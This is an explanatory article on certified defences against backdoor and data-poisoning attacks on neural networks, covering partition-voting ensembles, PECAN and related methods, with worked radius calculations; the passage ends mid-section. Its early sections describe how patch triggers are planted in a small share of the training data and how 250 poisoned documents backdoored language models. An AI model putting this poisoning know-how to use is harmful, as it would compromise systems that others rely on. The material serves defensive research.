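# Certified defences against backdoor triggers in neural networks

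## What is a backdoor trigger, and what does a certificate promise?

A neural network that classifies images learns from example pictures, each labelled with the right class. Developers usually gather many of these examples from the web or outside suppliers, so anyone who can slip examples into the collection gains some influence over the network. A backdoor attack uses this influence to make the network give an answer the attacker chose in advance whenever an input carries a certain pattern, called the trigger. On ordinary inputs, the network behaves as it should. A certified defence is a method of training or checking networks that proves, usually for one prediction at a time, that no attack within stated limits can change the result.

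### A simple attack

In *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling*, Qiao, Yang and Li (2019) ran a very simple form of the attack on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 training images. They pasted a 3×3-pixel trigger at a random place on about 1% of the training images, or about 500 in each pass through the data, and labelled them all as a single target class.

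During training, the learning algorithm adjusts the network's weights until its answers fit the labels. On clean images, the network learns to recognise the object. The poisoned images may show a frog, a truck and a ship, all labelled "aeroplane", with only the patch in common, so the network learns to answer "aeroplane" when the patch is present. At test time, it still classifies a frog correctly unless the image contains the patch, in which case it answers "aeroplane". Across 51 different patches, the average attack success rate, which is the share of inputs from other classes that the trigger moves into the target class, was 98.7%. Accuracy on clean images did not fall.

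The attack dates from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which applied it to handwritten digits and American traffic signs. With a sticker the size of a Post-it note as the trigger, the network classified more than 90% of stop signs bearing it as speed-limit signs. It also classified a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it on it as a speed-limit sign, with 95% confidence. Ordinary testing on held-out images does not reveal the backdoor, because the user has only clean images to test with, and on the digits the error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points.

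Later attackers have varied every part of this method. In a clean-label attack, they alter images but not their labels. According to NIST (2025), the US standards agency, this usually takes more poisoned examples but is more realistic, since someone other than the attacker often supplies the labels. The poison rate can also be far below 1%. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and found that 250 poisoned documents gave all of them a backdoor, though 100 did not. For the largest model, 250 documents was 0.00016% of the training text. If the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, a defence should state its limits as a number of examples, as most certified defences do.

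### Poisoning, evasion and the attack that joins them

An attacker can interfere before training or at test time. In poisoning without a trigger, the attacker changes the training data but not the test inputs, perhaps to have one particular picture misclassified. In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the training data alone and alters the test input, typically with a small change computed to make that particular network predict a different class. A backdoor attack combines the two, using poisoned training examples to create a weakness and a trigger in the test input to exploit it.

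A defence against only poisoning or only evasion can therefore fail against a backdoor attack, which combines the two. In *PECAN*, Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2023) used backdoors to break several certified defences, some built for poisoning without a trigger and others for evasion. The proofs behind those defences were correct, but they assumed a less capable attacker.

### Why test results are not enough

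Most backdoor defences come without a proof that they work. Researchers test them by running known attacks and measuring how far the attack success rate falls. This shows that a defence works against those attacks in that setting, but an attacker who knows the defence can try a different attack.

Many defences against evasion attacks have later been broken. NIST reports that one pair of researchers bypassed ten methods for detecting altered inputs, and another group later circumvented thirteen published defences by designing an attack for each. For backdoors, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 defence papers from leading conferences. Only about 58% considered an adaptive attacker, one who knows the defence and plans around it. Most used old, visible triggers, and the newest of the five most common attacks dated from 2021. When the reviewers re-ran a selection of defences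 on ImageNet-1K, a set of over a million photographs, only one kept the network accurate while pushing the attack success rate close to zero. The others either left the backdoor working or ruined the network's accuracy. A defence that works in hard cases can still fail in easy ones, and one left the original BadNets patch with a success rate of 93.8%.

A proof covers every attack within a set of permitted changes, called the perturbation set, rather than a list of particular attacks. This includes attacks that nobody has invented yet. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) gives this as the main reason for certification, because defences tuned to particular attacks tend not to generalise to new ones. However, somebody has to choose the boundary of the set, and the proof does not show whether an attack just outside it would succeed.

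### The guarantee in symbols

Let D be the clean training data and x a clean test input. Write A(D, x) for the answer that a model gives on x after the learning algorithm A has trained it on D. The attacker may replace D by any dataset in a set S(D, r), which contains every dataset within r insertions or deletions of D. The attacker may also replace x by any input in a set π(x), for example every image that differs from x in at most nine pixels. Zhang and colleagues then define robustness to a backdoor attack as follows:

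for every D′ in S(D, r) and every x′ in π(x): A(D′, x′) = A(D, x).

This condition means that the model trained on the tampered data makes the same prediction on the tampered input as the model trained on clean data makes on the clean input. If r is zero, the training data are clean and the condition reduces to robustness against evasion. If π(x) contains only x, it reduces to robustness against poisoning without a trigger.

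Under this definition, changing an existing example counts as two changes, one deletion and one insertion. The CIFAR-10 attack above would therefore count as about 1,000 changes if the attacker altered 500 images already in the collection, and 500 if the attacker added new ones. The nine-pixel set covers every 3×3 patch in every colour and at every position, along with scattered changes that no sensible attacker would use. The definition also assumes that the attacker can change only data and that the defender controls the training procedure.

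Rose and Oprea (2026) define the sets differently in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*. They set separate limits on the number of corrupted examples, how far each one's features may move, how far its label may move, and how far the test input may move. Their attacker can replace examples but not insert or delete them. Raising one limit usually means lowering the others, so they describe a region of tolerable attacks instead of a single number.

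*Pre-trained Encoders in Self-Supervised Learning Improve Secure and Privacy-preserving Supervised Learning* (2022) uses a narrower guarantee. Its proof keeps the test input fixed, including the trigger, and varies only the training data, showing that A(D′, x′) = A(D, x′). Poisoning therefore cannot have changed the answer to the triggered input, but the trigger may still change the answer by itself. That effect is probably slight for a tiny patch on a photograph. It could be large for malware detectors, where an attacker can choose the features a detector relies on most as the trigger.

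All of these definitions refer to the clean data D, but the defender has only the data that arrived, which may be poisoned. Zhang and colleagues address this with a symmetry argument. If r insertions and deletions turn D into D′, then r deletions and insertions turn D′ back into D, and the same holds for small changes to the input. The defender can therefore run the computation on the suspect data and the suspect input, and conclude that the answer equals the one that clean data and a clean input would have produced, provided that the attacker made no more than r changes. The certificate cannot establish whether the attacker stayed within that limit.

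### Certified radius and certified accuracy

For a fixed π(x), the certified radius of a prediction is the largest r for which the proof holds. This radius differs from input to input, so *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes a certificate as a lower bound on the tampering needed to change one particular classification. Some earlier work bounded only the average accuracy over a population of inputs, which guarantees nothing about any single input.

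The guarantee equates two answers, and the true label appears nowhere in it. A model that answers "cat" to everything has an unlimited certified radius on every input. If the model trained on clean data misreads an image, a certificate only proves that the attacker cannot disturb the mistake. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and with a certified radius of at least a given size. Take ten invented test inputs:

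| Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | right | right | right | right | right | right | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| Certified radius | none | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 1 | 7 |

Ordinary accuracy is 80%. Certified accuracy at radius 0 is 70%, because input 1 has no certificate even against a trigger alone. It is 50% at radius 2 (inputs 4 to 8), 20% at radius 5, and zero at radius 10. Input 10 never counts, although its radius is among the largest. At radius 2, an attacker who makes up to two insertions or deletions and adds any permitted trigger cannot reduce accuracy on these ten inputs below 50%. Within that limit, the attacker can relabel only one image.

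Real accuracy under attack may well be higher than certified accuracy. Li, Xie and Li (2020) explain in *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness against evasion, that exact verification is computationally intractable for networks of common sizes, so most methods compute a conservative bound. When such a method fails to certify an input, an attack may exist, or the bound may be too loose. Testing against known attacks can instead overestimate accuracy, because a stronger attack may exist. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) likewise places the true accuracy between certified accuracy and accuracy under known attacks.

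### Deterministic and probabilistic certificates

A deterministic certificate is always valid if its assumptions hold, while a probabilistic one may be wrong with a small probability α, which the defender sets in advance, often at 0.1%. Probabilistic certificates mostly come from randomized smoothing, a technique that adds random noise many times and predicts the most frequent answer. The defender can't try all possible noise, so they estimate the frequencies from a sample, and these estimates can be wrong. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), with probability at least 1 − α, the prediction procedure either abstains or returns the smoothed model's true answer.

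The α is the maximum chance that the defender's random noise samples produce a false certificate for a non-robust input. It is not the share of attacks that succeed, and a cleverer attacker cannot raise it. Over 10,000 non-robust inputs, an α of 0.1% allows up to ten false certificates on average.

For evasion, each additional sample requires one more run of the network, which takes little compute. For poisoning, the noise goes into the training data, so each sample requires training a new model. Zhang and colleagues object that probabilistic backdoor defences typically need thousands of models for a single test input. A statistical correction lets the defender reuse the models, but only for a fixed number of predictions. Deterministic methods can reuse their models indefinitely, but training must give the same model whenever the data are the same, or A(D, x) has no definite value. Levine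 and Feizi ensure this by sorting the training examples and fixing the random seed.

### Two defenders and what each must cover

All of this suits a defender who trains a model on untrusted data and can split the data, add noise to them or train many models and combine their votes. Other defenders receive a finished model from a contractor or an online repository and have no control over its training. Gu and colleagues considered both sources. They also showed that further training does not reliably remove a backdoor: after their backdoored network for American traffic signs was retrained on Swedish signs, its accuracy was 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on images with the trigger. The radius r is of little use to a defender who receives a finished model, because the training data may be unavailable and a malicious supplier could have set the weights by hand. Yet Abad and colleagues classify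 nearly 60% of published defences as methods for already trained models.

These defences certify different kinds of detection, and neither certifies individual predictions. CBD, a detector that Xiang and colleagues published in 2023, certifies that, under stated conditions, an inspection will recognise a backdoored model. *RPP* (2026) certifies the detection of poisoned examples before training begins.

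Someone who has a trained model may also try to find the triggers that activate its backdoor. Qiao and colleagues planted a backdoor with one 3×3 patch, then searched the trained network many times from random starting points and kept finding different patches that worked. These patches formed a continuous region among all possible patches, and many had a higher attack success rate than the attacker's original. Training the network not to respond to one of them may leave the others effective.

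Coverage can thus refer to poisoned examples, to changes in the test input, or to the triggers that work on a trained model. The defender sets limits on poisoned examples and input changes, r and π(x), in advance, and a proof covers everything within those limits, whether or not it would work as an attack. The set of working triggers depends on the particular network, and nobody, including the attacker, knows it in advance. A defender who finds some of these triggers by searching has no proof that the search found them all.

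## How does voting over separate parts of the training data limit poisoning?

Certifying a prediction against poisoning requires an upper limit on what a few poisoned examples can do. That limit is very hard to compute for an ordinary network trained on all the data at once. Deep Partition Aggregation, which Levine and Feizi introduced in 2020, avoids the problem by dividing the training data into parts, training one sub-model on each part, and having the sub-models vote on the prediction. Most of the sub-models therefore never train on a given poisoned example. This kind of voting is still the state of the art for images, according to *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

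### Splitting, training and voting

The defender chooses the number of parts, k. A fixed rule called a hash function turns each training example into a whole number, and the remainder after dividing that number by k is the number of the part the example goes into. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values. With 50 parts, an image whose pixel values sum to 301,207 goes into part 7.

The hash must depend only on the example itself. If the defender instead assigned images to parts by their order in the file, an attacker could insert one image at the top, which would push every later image into a different part and alter all k sub-models. With a hash, inserting or deleting one example changes only one part.

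Next, the defender trains a sub-model on each part. Levine and Feizi fix a different random seed for each part, which keeps training repeatable and makes the sub-models' outputs less correlated. At test time, every sub-model predicts a class for the input, and the defence outputs the class with the most votes. Ties go to the class with the lower number.

### Half the gap between the top two classes

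Let c be the winning class, with n_c votes, and let c′ be any other class, with n_c′ votes. One insertion or deletion changes one part, hence at most one sub-model and at most one vote. In the worst case that vote moves from c to c′, so c loses one vote, c′ gains one, and the gap between them shrinks by two. After r insertions or deletions it has shrunk by at most 2r. The winner therefore stays the same as long as, for every other class c′,

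n_c ≥ n_c′ + 2r + t,

where t is 1 if c′ has a lower class number than c, and so would win a tie, and 0 otherwise. The largest r that satisfies this condition is the certified radius:

radius = ⌊(n_c − max(n_c′ + t)) / 2⌋,

where the maximum runs over all the other classes and the brackets mean rounding down.

For example, 50 sub-models might classify a photograph with 32 votes for cat, 14 for dog, and 4 for other classes. If the classes are numbered alphabetically, cat wins a tie against dog, so t is 0 and the radius is (32 − 14) / 2 = 9. Nine poisoned examples in nine different parts could switch nine votes from cat to dog, but cat would still win the tie at 23 votes each. A tenth in another part could make the count 22 to 24, and dog would win. If dog had the lower class number, it would win ties, and the radius would be 8.

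The worst case assumed by the proof is often far from what happens. Several poisoned examples may fall into the same part, where together they change only one vote, and one odd image among a thousand will rarely change a sub-model's answer. The proof can't rely on poisoned images sharing a part, because an attacker who knows the hash can adjust each image's pixel sum to place it in a chosen part. It also makes no assumptions about how the sub-models work, so it has to allow for one image changing a sub-model's answer. Ghitu and Wicker (2026) adapt the vote to generated text, under the name Targeted Partition Aggregation, in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*. They likewise assume that one changed example gives the attacker full control of that part's vote.

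Replacing an example can count as two changes. When an attacker alters an image, the original disappears from its part, which may change that part's vote. The altered image has a different pixel sum, so it may land in another part and change that part's vote too. A radius of 9 therefore covers nine insertions but only four replacements. Relabelling an image counts as only one change, because the pixel sum ignores the label and the image stays in the same part. The ensemble in the example therefore withstands nine relabelled images.

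### The cost of more parts

With k sub-models, the radius can never exceed k/2, so a defender who wants large certificates needs many parts. But each sub-model then has less to learn from. Levine and Feizi measured the trade-off on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of 60,000 handwritten digits:

| Training data | Parts | Images per part | Sub-model accuracy | Ensemble accuracy | Median radius |
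|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |

The median radius is the number of insertions or deletions at which the certified accuracy is 50%. These were the first certificates for individual predictions against an attacker who can insert and delete training examples, and their median radius is over 500 changes for digits but nine for photographs. A network can learn something about digits from 20 images. Sub-models that are right only half the time can still produce a correct vote for 93% of images, because their mistakes are spread over nine wrong classes. Photographs are harder to classify, and with 1,000 parts the ensemble misclassifies more than half of the CIFAR-10 test images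 even without an attack, so there is no median radius to report.

Nine is far below the roughly 500 images that Qiao and colleagues poisoned in their patch attack on CIFAR-10. An ensemble of 50 sub-models cannot certify any prediction against more than 25 changes.

Better voting rules may not close that gap. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that if a learner needs n clean examples to predict accurately, a training set of N examples can tolerate poisoned examples only up to a number proportional to N/n. If the conjecture holds, Deep Partition Aggregation is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided its sub-models learn from as few examples as any method can. Large gains would then have to come from sub-models that need less data.

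A variant that Levine and Feizi built for attackers who change only labels gives some support for this. Because the images are trustworthy, all the sub-models can share visual features learned from the whole unlabelled collection, and each needs the labels in its own part only for the last step. With 1,000 parts on CIFAR-10, sub-model accuracy was 75.8% instead of 23.2%, and the median radius was 392 label changes.

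Splitting the data lowers accuracy when data are scarce to begin with. Gosch and colleagues tried the method on Cora-ML, a standard graph dataset in which a network assigns each node to one of seven classes. Dividing the labelled nodes into 281 parts left an average of four labels in each, fewer than the number of classes. Even with only 80 parts, accuracy was close to 40%, against about 79% for one network trained on the undivided data. Their remedy is to generate extra labels and links for each part before training, using only that part's data. A poisoned label therefore still affects only one vote, and the proof still holds.

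### Overlapping parts, run-offs and random samples

Several groups have tried to get larger certificates from the same data. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) introduces Finite Aggregation, a method in which the sub-models' training sets overlap. The defender splits the data into kd small parts instead of k, and copies each part into the training sets of d different sub-models. Each of the kd sub-models trains on about 1/k of the data, as before. A poisoned example reaches d of the kd sub-models, the same share of the vote as one out of k.

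The gain comes from counting the damage more exactly. Suppose that d is 4, and that the four sub-models that share a small part vote cat, cat, dog and deer. An attacker who wants dog to win can poison that part and shift the gap between cat and dog by two for each cat vote, one for the deer vote and nothing for the dog vote. The total is five, whereas the original proof would have allowed for eight. The certificate adds up the shifts from the r most damaging small parts and checks whether their sum could close the gap.

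On CIFAR-10 with k = 50 and d = 32, this raised certified accuracy at ten changes from 46.4% to 50.3%. The largest gains were 3.1 percentage points on MNIST, 3.9 on CIFAR-10 and 4.8 on a German traffic sign dataset. Accuracy without an attack barely changed. The method needs more computation, since the CIFAR-10 result required 1,600 sub-models instead of 50.

*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) changes how the votes are counted but not how the sub-models are trained. In the cat-and-dog example, four sub-models voted for neither of the leading classes, and a plain count ignores how they score cat and dog. A neural network computes a score for every class, so even a sub-model that votes for deer ranks cat against dog. The method therefore adds a second round in which every sub-model votes for one of the top two classes from the first. If all four sub-models score cat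 higher, cat wins the second round 36 to 14, and the attacker needs at least 12 changes, instead of 10, to make dog win that round. If all four score dog higher, cat wins 32 to 18 and eight changes may be enough, so the run-off can also shrink the radius of a single prediction.

The second round also gives the attacker new ways to change the prediction. One is to lift two classes above cat in the first round, so that cat misses the run-off. Another is to lift deer above dog in the first round, which can mean taking votes away from dog, and then have deer beat cat in the second. The certificate must assume the attacker uses whichever way needs the fewest changes to the training data.

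Adding the run-off to Deep Partition Aggregation raised certified accuracy by up to 4.7 points on MNIST, 3.1 on CIFAR-10 and 3.2 on traffic signs, with no extra training. Training on 250 parts of CIFAR-10 took about 3 hours on one graphics card, compared with 47.3 hours for Finite Aggregation with d = 16.

*Run-Off Election* also reports a much larger gain over Finite Aggregation, of 27.7 points at 20 changes on CIFAR-10. Most of this gain comes from stronger sub-models, for which Rezaei and colleagues trained 32 networks on each part and averaged their scores. The run-off itself added at most 3.7 points to this stronger ensemble on CIFAR-10. The size of the gain is also puzzling, because doubling the networks per part from 16 to 32 raised certified accuracy at 20 changes from 27.5% to 47.6% on CIFAR-10 but changed the traffic-sign results by less than half a point.

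Bagging, short for bootstrap aggregating, is an older technique in which each sub-model trains on a random sample of the data. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020) proved a certificate for it in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, at about the same time as Levine and Feizi proved theirs. In one experiment they trained 1,000 sub-models on MNIST, each on 100 images drawn at random from the 60,000. If an attacker has replaced 100 of the 60,000 images, a sample of 100 has about an 85% chance of containing none of them, since (1 − 100/60,000)^100 ≈ 0.85. About 15% of the sub-models therefore train on poisoned images, and a prediction is safe if the leading class is ahead by more than about 31% of the vote. Jia and colleagues certified 91.1% of the test images at this level of poisoning.

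This certificate is probabilistic, with 99.9% confidence for the whole test set together, but it allows random training and counts a replaced image as one change, because there is no hash to send the altered version to another part. Deep Partition Aggregation counts each replacement as two changes. On MNIST, with 1,200 parts, Wang and colleagues report 92.1% for it at 100 changes and 86.5% at 200. It is therefore slightly ahead of bagging against 100 insertions and behind it against 100 replacements, although the two groups used different networks. On CIFAR-10, against ten inserted images, Wang and colleagues report more than 46% for Deep Partition Aggregation and less than 40% for methods based on random samples.

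All these percentages assume that the attacker can choose a new set of poisoned examples for each test image, but in reality one poisoned training set has to work for all of them. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, compute the largest number of predictions that a single attack can change. This collective measure matters for backdoors because an attacker usually wants one trigger to work on many inputs. They also propose choosing the samples by a hash instead of at random, which limits how many sub-models any one example can reach. Wang and colleagues compared the image-by-image and collective measures for a single change on CIFAR-10 with 50 parts and found a small difference, with 67.9% image by image and 68.8% collectively. They did not repeat the comparison for larger attacks, which require much more computation.

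### Looking inside the sub-models

Defenders need so many parts because they assume that one changed example can flip a vote. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, replace this assumption with a calculation for attackers who change only labels. For each part, their method, EnsembleCert, calculates how many labels the attacker must change to make that part's sub-model vote for a given class. It then searches for the combination of switched votes that changes the winner with the fewest label changes. If every switch in the cat-and-dog example took five label changes, the attacker would need ten switches and 50 label changes, and the radius would rise from 9 to 49.

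The difficult step is the calculation for each sub-model. Mohgaonkar and colleagues carry it out mainly for networks of infinite width, an idealisation in which the trained network has an exact formula. The network's score for a class is a weighted sum of the training labels, and each weight depends on how the network relates that training image to the test image. With two classes, the attacker does best by flipping the labels that contribute most to the current answer until it changes, and the number of flips needed is quick to compute. With more classes, the method computes upper and lower bounds on that number, which nearly coincided in the experiments.

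On CIFAR-10, splitting the training data into ten parts gave a median certified radius of 219 label changes, while 1,000 parts gave 173. On MNIST, 12 parts gave 356 and 1,200 parts gave 82. In several comparisons, a single model trained on all the data did better than any ensemble. On CIFAR-10, such a model kept some certified accuracy up to 1,000 label changes, or 2% of the training set. The proof technique was therefore responsible for part of the apparent need for many parts.

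It is uncertain how far this carries over to ordinary networks. The pattern appeared when Mohgaonkar and colleagues trained with a strong penalty against fitting individual labels too closely; with a weak penalty, more parts helped. The formula is only an approximation for networks of finite width. The figure of 173 is also for their own wide model. Levine and Feizi had reached a median of 392 label changes with 1,000 parts, taken over all test images, whereas Mohgaonkar and colleagues counted only the correctly classified ones. EnsembleCert also does not cover backdoor attacks that paste a patch onto training images, because these change the images as well as the labels.

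### What the vote proves about an input with a trigger

Nothing in the derivation of the radius requires a clean test input. The defender can count the votes on any image x′, including one that carries a trigger. If the attacker has made no more changes to the training data than the radius for x′ allows, then

A(D′, x′) = A(D, x′).

Suppose an attacker inserts five poisoned images to teach the ensemble that a certain patch means "dog", and then shows it a cat with the patch. At most five of the 50 sub-models have trained on the poisoned images, and the other 45 are the same as they would have been without the attack. If the radius for the patched cat is at least 5, the poisoned ensemble gives the same answer for that image as the clean ensemble would have given.

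The stronger guarantee in Zhang and colleagues' definition, A(D′, x′) = A(D, x), requires the poisoned ensemble to give the patched cat the same answer that the clean ensemble gives the unpatched cat. Voting cannot guarantee this, because it limits how many sub-models the poisoned data can reach, but not how a clean sub-model classifies the patched image. The patch might cover the cat's face or contain a small picture of a dog, and all 50 clean sub-models might vote for dog, with a radius of 24. The certificate would be correct, since poisoning didn't cause the mistake, but the attacker would still get the answer they wanted. Zhang and colleagues report using backdoors to break certified defences, including Deep Partition Aggregation.

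The distinction also affects how to read published results, because researchers normally compute certified accuracy on clean test images, and the radius for the clean cat image does not apply to the patched one. The clean ensemble might split 32 to 14 on the clean image and 26 to 20 once the patch hides part of the cat. The radius would then fall from 9 to 3, and four poisoned examples might change the answer.

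A heavy attack can produce a large radius. If Qiao and colleagues' 500 poisoned images were spread over 50 parts, each part would contain about ten among its 1,000 images, the same 1% as in the whole collection. Every sub-model would probably learn the backdoor. If the target class were "dog", the patched cat would receive close to 50 votes for dog and a radius close to 24. That guarantee holds only for attackers who make at most that many changes.

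To reach the stronger guarantee, a defence must also limit how much the trigger can affect each sub-model. PECAN does this by checking every vote against all permitted triggers. Other defences try to do it by combining the partition with random noise.

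## How can the vote also withstand a trigger in the input?

PECAN, short for Partitioning data and Ensembling of Certified neurAl Networks, combines the vote of Deep Partition Aggregation with a proof about each sub-model's answer. The defender hashes the training examples into n parts and trains one sub-model on each, as before. Every sub-model then classifies the input x. For each sub-model, a separate procedure tries to prove that its answer would be the same for every input in π(x), the set of versions of x that the attacker could produce. If the procedure finds no proof, that sub-model abstains. The defender then counts the votes and computes a certified radius.

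The partition limits how many sub-models the poisoned examples can reach, and the proofs identify the sub-models whose predictions the trigger cannot change. PECAN can use any evasion certification method for these proofs, so it can benefit from improvements in that field. An abstaining sub-model still helps choose the ensemble's answer, but the certificate treats its vote as one the attacker controls.

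### Proving that one answer is stable

Zhang and colleagues use CROWN-IBP for malware detection and for the comparison with an earlier defence described below. A different group, Zhang, Chen and colleagues, introduced the method in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019). It replaces each number inside the network with a range. Suppose a neuron computes 2a − 3b + 1, and the attacker can vary a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3. The neuron's output then lies between 0.9 and 1.9. Repeating this calculation layer by layer gives a lower bound on the gap between the winning class's score and each other class's score. If all these bounds are above zero, no permitted change can alter the answer.

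Simple ranges are often too wide because they ignore how neurons depend on each other. If two neurons always output the same value, somewhere between 0 and 1, their difference is always zero, but the computed range for that difference is −1 to 1. CROWN-IBP reduces this problem by working backwards from the output with linear bounds, which are tighter but slower to compute. It also uses its bounds during training to minimise an upper limit on the error over all permitted changes. Even so, when the attacker could shift every pixel by up to 8/255 of its full range, the method could not prove a correct answer for 66.94% of CIFAR-10 test images.

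For patches on images, Zhang and colleagues use *PatchGuard++* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021). It requires a network whose internal features each depend on only a small window of the image, so that a patch can corrupt only a limited block of features. The defence slides a mask across the features and classifies the image again at each position. If any masked answer differs from the unmasked one and its confidence is above a set threshold, the defence raises an alert.

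Suppose every masked answer for a clean image is correct and confident. Wherever the attacker puts a patch, at least one mask position hides all the features it corrupts, and the answer there is the same as for the clean image. If the patch changes the unmasked answer, it differs from that masked answer and the defence raises an alert. PatchGuard++ therefore proves that the output will be either the correct label or an alert. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, Xiang and Mittal proved this for 91.8% of images against a patch covering 2% of the pixels. CROWN-IBP instead proves that the label itself stays the same, which PECAN's certificate requires.

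Neither method covers triggers outside π(x). *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) notes that this kind of certification works against triggers that are small changes to the input, but not against triggers that are physical objects or meaningful features of a scene. Making π(x) larger is not always a solution, because some small changes should change the answer, such as a horizontal line at the top of a handwritten 1, which can turn it into a 7.

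### From stable votes to a radius

Let N1 be the number of sub-models that vote for the winning class and have a proof of stability, N2 the corresponding number for the runner-up, and N3 the number of sub-models that abstain. The attacker makes r insertions or deletions in the training data and adds a trigger to the input. The poisoning changes at most r parts of the training data. A sub-model trained on none of those parts is the same as it would have been without the attack, and if its answer has a proof of stability, the trigger cannot change that answer.

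In the worst case, all r poisoned sub-models had provably stable votes for the winner, and they all switch to the runner-up. Every abstaining sub-model also votes for the runner-up. The winner keeps at least N1 − r votes, and the runner-up has at most N2 + r + N3. The winner therefore stays ahead as long as

N1 − r ≥ N2 + r + N3 + t,

where t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. The largest r that satisfies this condition is the certified radius:

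radius = ⌊(N1 − N2 − N3 − t) / 2⌋.

The photograph in the previous section received 32 votes for cat, 14 for dog and 4 for other classes. If the proof fails for six of the cat votes, four of the dog votes and one of the others, then N1 = 26, N2 = 10 and N3 = 11. Since cat wins ties, the radius is (26 − 10 − 11) / 2 = 2.5, which rounds down to 2. With two poisoned parts, cat still wins by 24 votes to 23 at worst. With three, dog could win by 24 to 23. Deep Partition Aggregation gave the same photograph a radius of 9, but that radius holds only if the attacker does not alter the photograph.

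If N1 − N2 − N3 − t is negative, the prediction has no certificate, even if the training data are clean. If it is 0 or 1, the radius is 0, so a trigger alone cannot change the answer, but a trigger combined with one poisoned example might.

How much an abstention lowers the radius depends on how the sub-model voted. When a cat voter abstains, N1 falls by one and N3 rises by one, so the radius falls by one, as much as the attacker gains by poisoning a part. When a dog voter abstains, the radius stays the same, because the worst case already counts that vote for dog. When a voter for another class abstains, the radius falls by half, because the attacker can now move that vote to dog. In the example, the six cat voters lower the radius by six and the voter for another class lowers it by the remaining half, before rounding.

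The published formula can overstate the radius when there are more than two classes. Zhang and colleagues choose the runner-up by counting all votes, including those without a proof, but a different class may have more provably stable votes. Suppose the stable votes are 26 for cat, 8 for dog and 10 for deer, and six more sub-models abstain because their votes, four for dog and two for cat, lack a proof. Dog is the runner-up with 12 votes, which gives a radius of (26 − 8 − 6) / 2 = 6. But an attacker who poisons six cat voters and wins over all six abstainers can give deer 22 votes against 20 for cat. The defender can correct the formula by computing a radius for every rival class and taking the smallest, which here gives the true radius of 5. Tasks with two classes, such as malware detection, do not have this problem.

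### Certifying from poisoned data

This derivation starts from clean training data D and a clean input x. Zhang and colleagues use the symmetry argument described earlier to prove a second theorem for a defender who has only the suspect versions, D′ and x′. The defender trains the sub-models on D′, looks for a proof of stability around x′ and computes r with the same formula. If the attacker made no more than r changes to the data, the certificate around D′ and x′ also covers D and x, so the vote gives the same answer as it would have with D and x.

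The theorem requires the changes in π to be reversible, as they are when the attacker may set any three features to any values. Suppose a malware author can add content to a file but cannot remove any without breaking the program. If π allows only additions, π(x) contains the triggered file x′, but π(x′) does not contain the original file x, so the defender would have to prove stability under removals instead.

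### Comparison with an earlier certified defence

Before PECAN, BagFlip was the best certified defence against backdoors. It trains sub-models on random samples of the data with random noise added. Zhang and colleagues compared the two defences against an attacker who can change one feature of an input. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and EMBER, a malware dataset with 600,000 training files, each described by 2,351 features.

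On CIFAR-10 and EMBER, PECAN had higher certified accuracy than BagFlip at every level of poisoning, and similar ordinary accuracy. BagFlip can certify little without strong noise. On MNIST it can change each pixel with a probability of 20%, but on CIFAR-10 and EMBER Zhang and colleagues had to reduce the probability to 5% to keep the sub-models accurate.

The MNIST result depends on the type of network. When both defences used simple fully connected networks, PECAN with 3,000 parts was ahead throughout. When BagFlip used the convolutional networks of its original design, PECAN was ahead only until the attacker had modified 0.63% of the training images. Between 0.98% and 1.63%, BagFlip could still certify some predictions, while PECAN could certify none. Because a modified image counts as two changes for PECAN, 3,000 sub-models cannot certify against more than 750 modified images, or 1.25%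 of MNIST. BagFlip counts a modification as one change, but its guarantee does not cover insertions or deletions.

The limit is much lower on photographs. With 100 parts, PECAN cannot certify any CIFAR-10 prediction against more than 25 modified images out of 50,000. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that its radii are small on CIFAR-10 and EMBER.

PECAN also needed less computation to certify predictions. Training 3,000 sub-models on MNIST took 10.5 hours on one graphics card, and the formula above then gives the radius. BagFlip needed eight hours just to prepare a table for computing its radii. PECAN's advantage may have shrunk, because Rose and Oprea have since reproduced BagFlip's certificates with a calculation that is much faster when the attacker can change only a few features.

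### Results under two attacks

Zhang and colleagues also trained PECAN on poisoned data and measured how often the attacks succeeded. For the BadNets attack, they put patches on 0.2% of the training images in MNIST and in a 10,000-image, two-class subset of CIFAR-10. The patches measured 4×4 pixels on MNIST and 8×8 on CIFAR-10.

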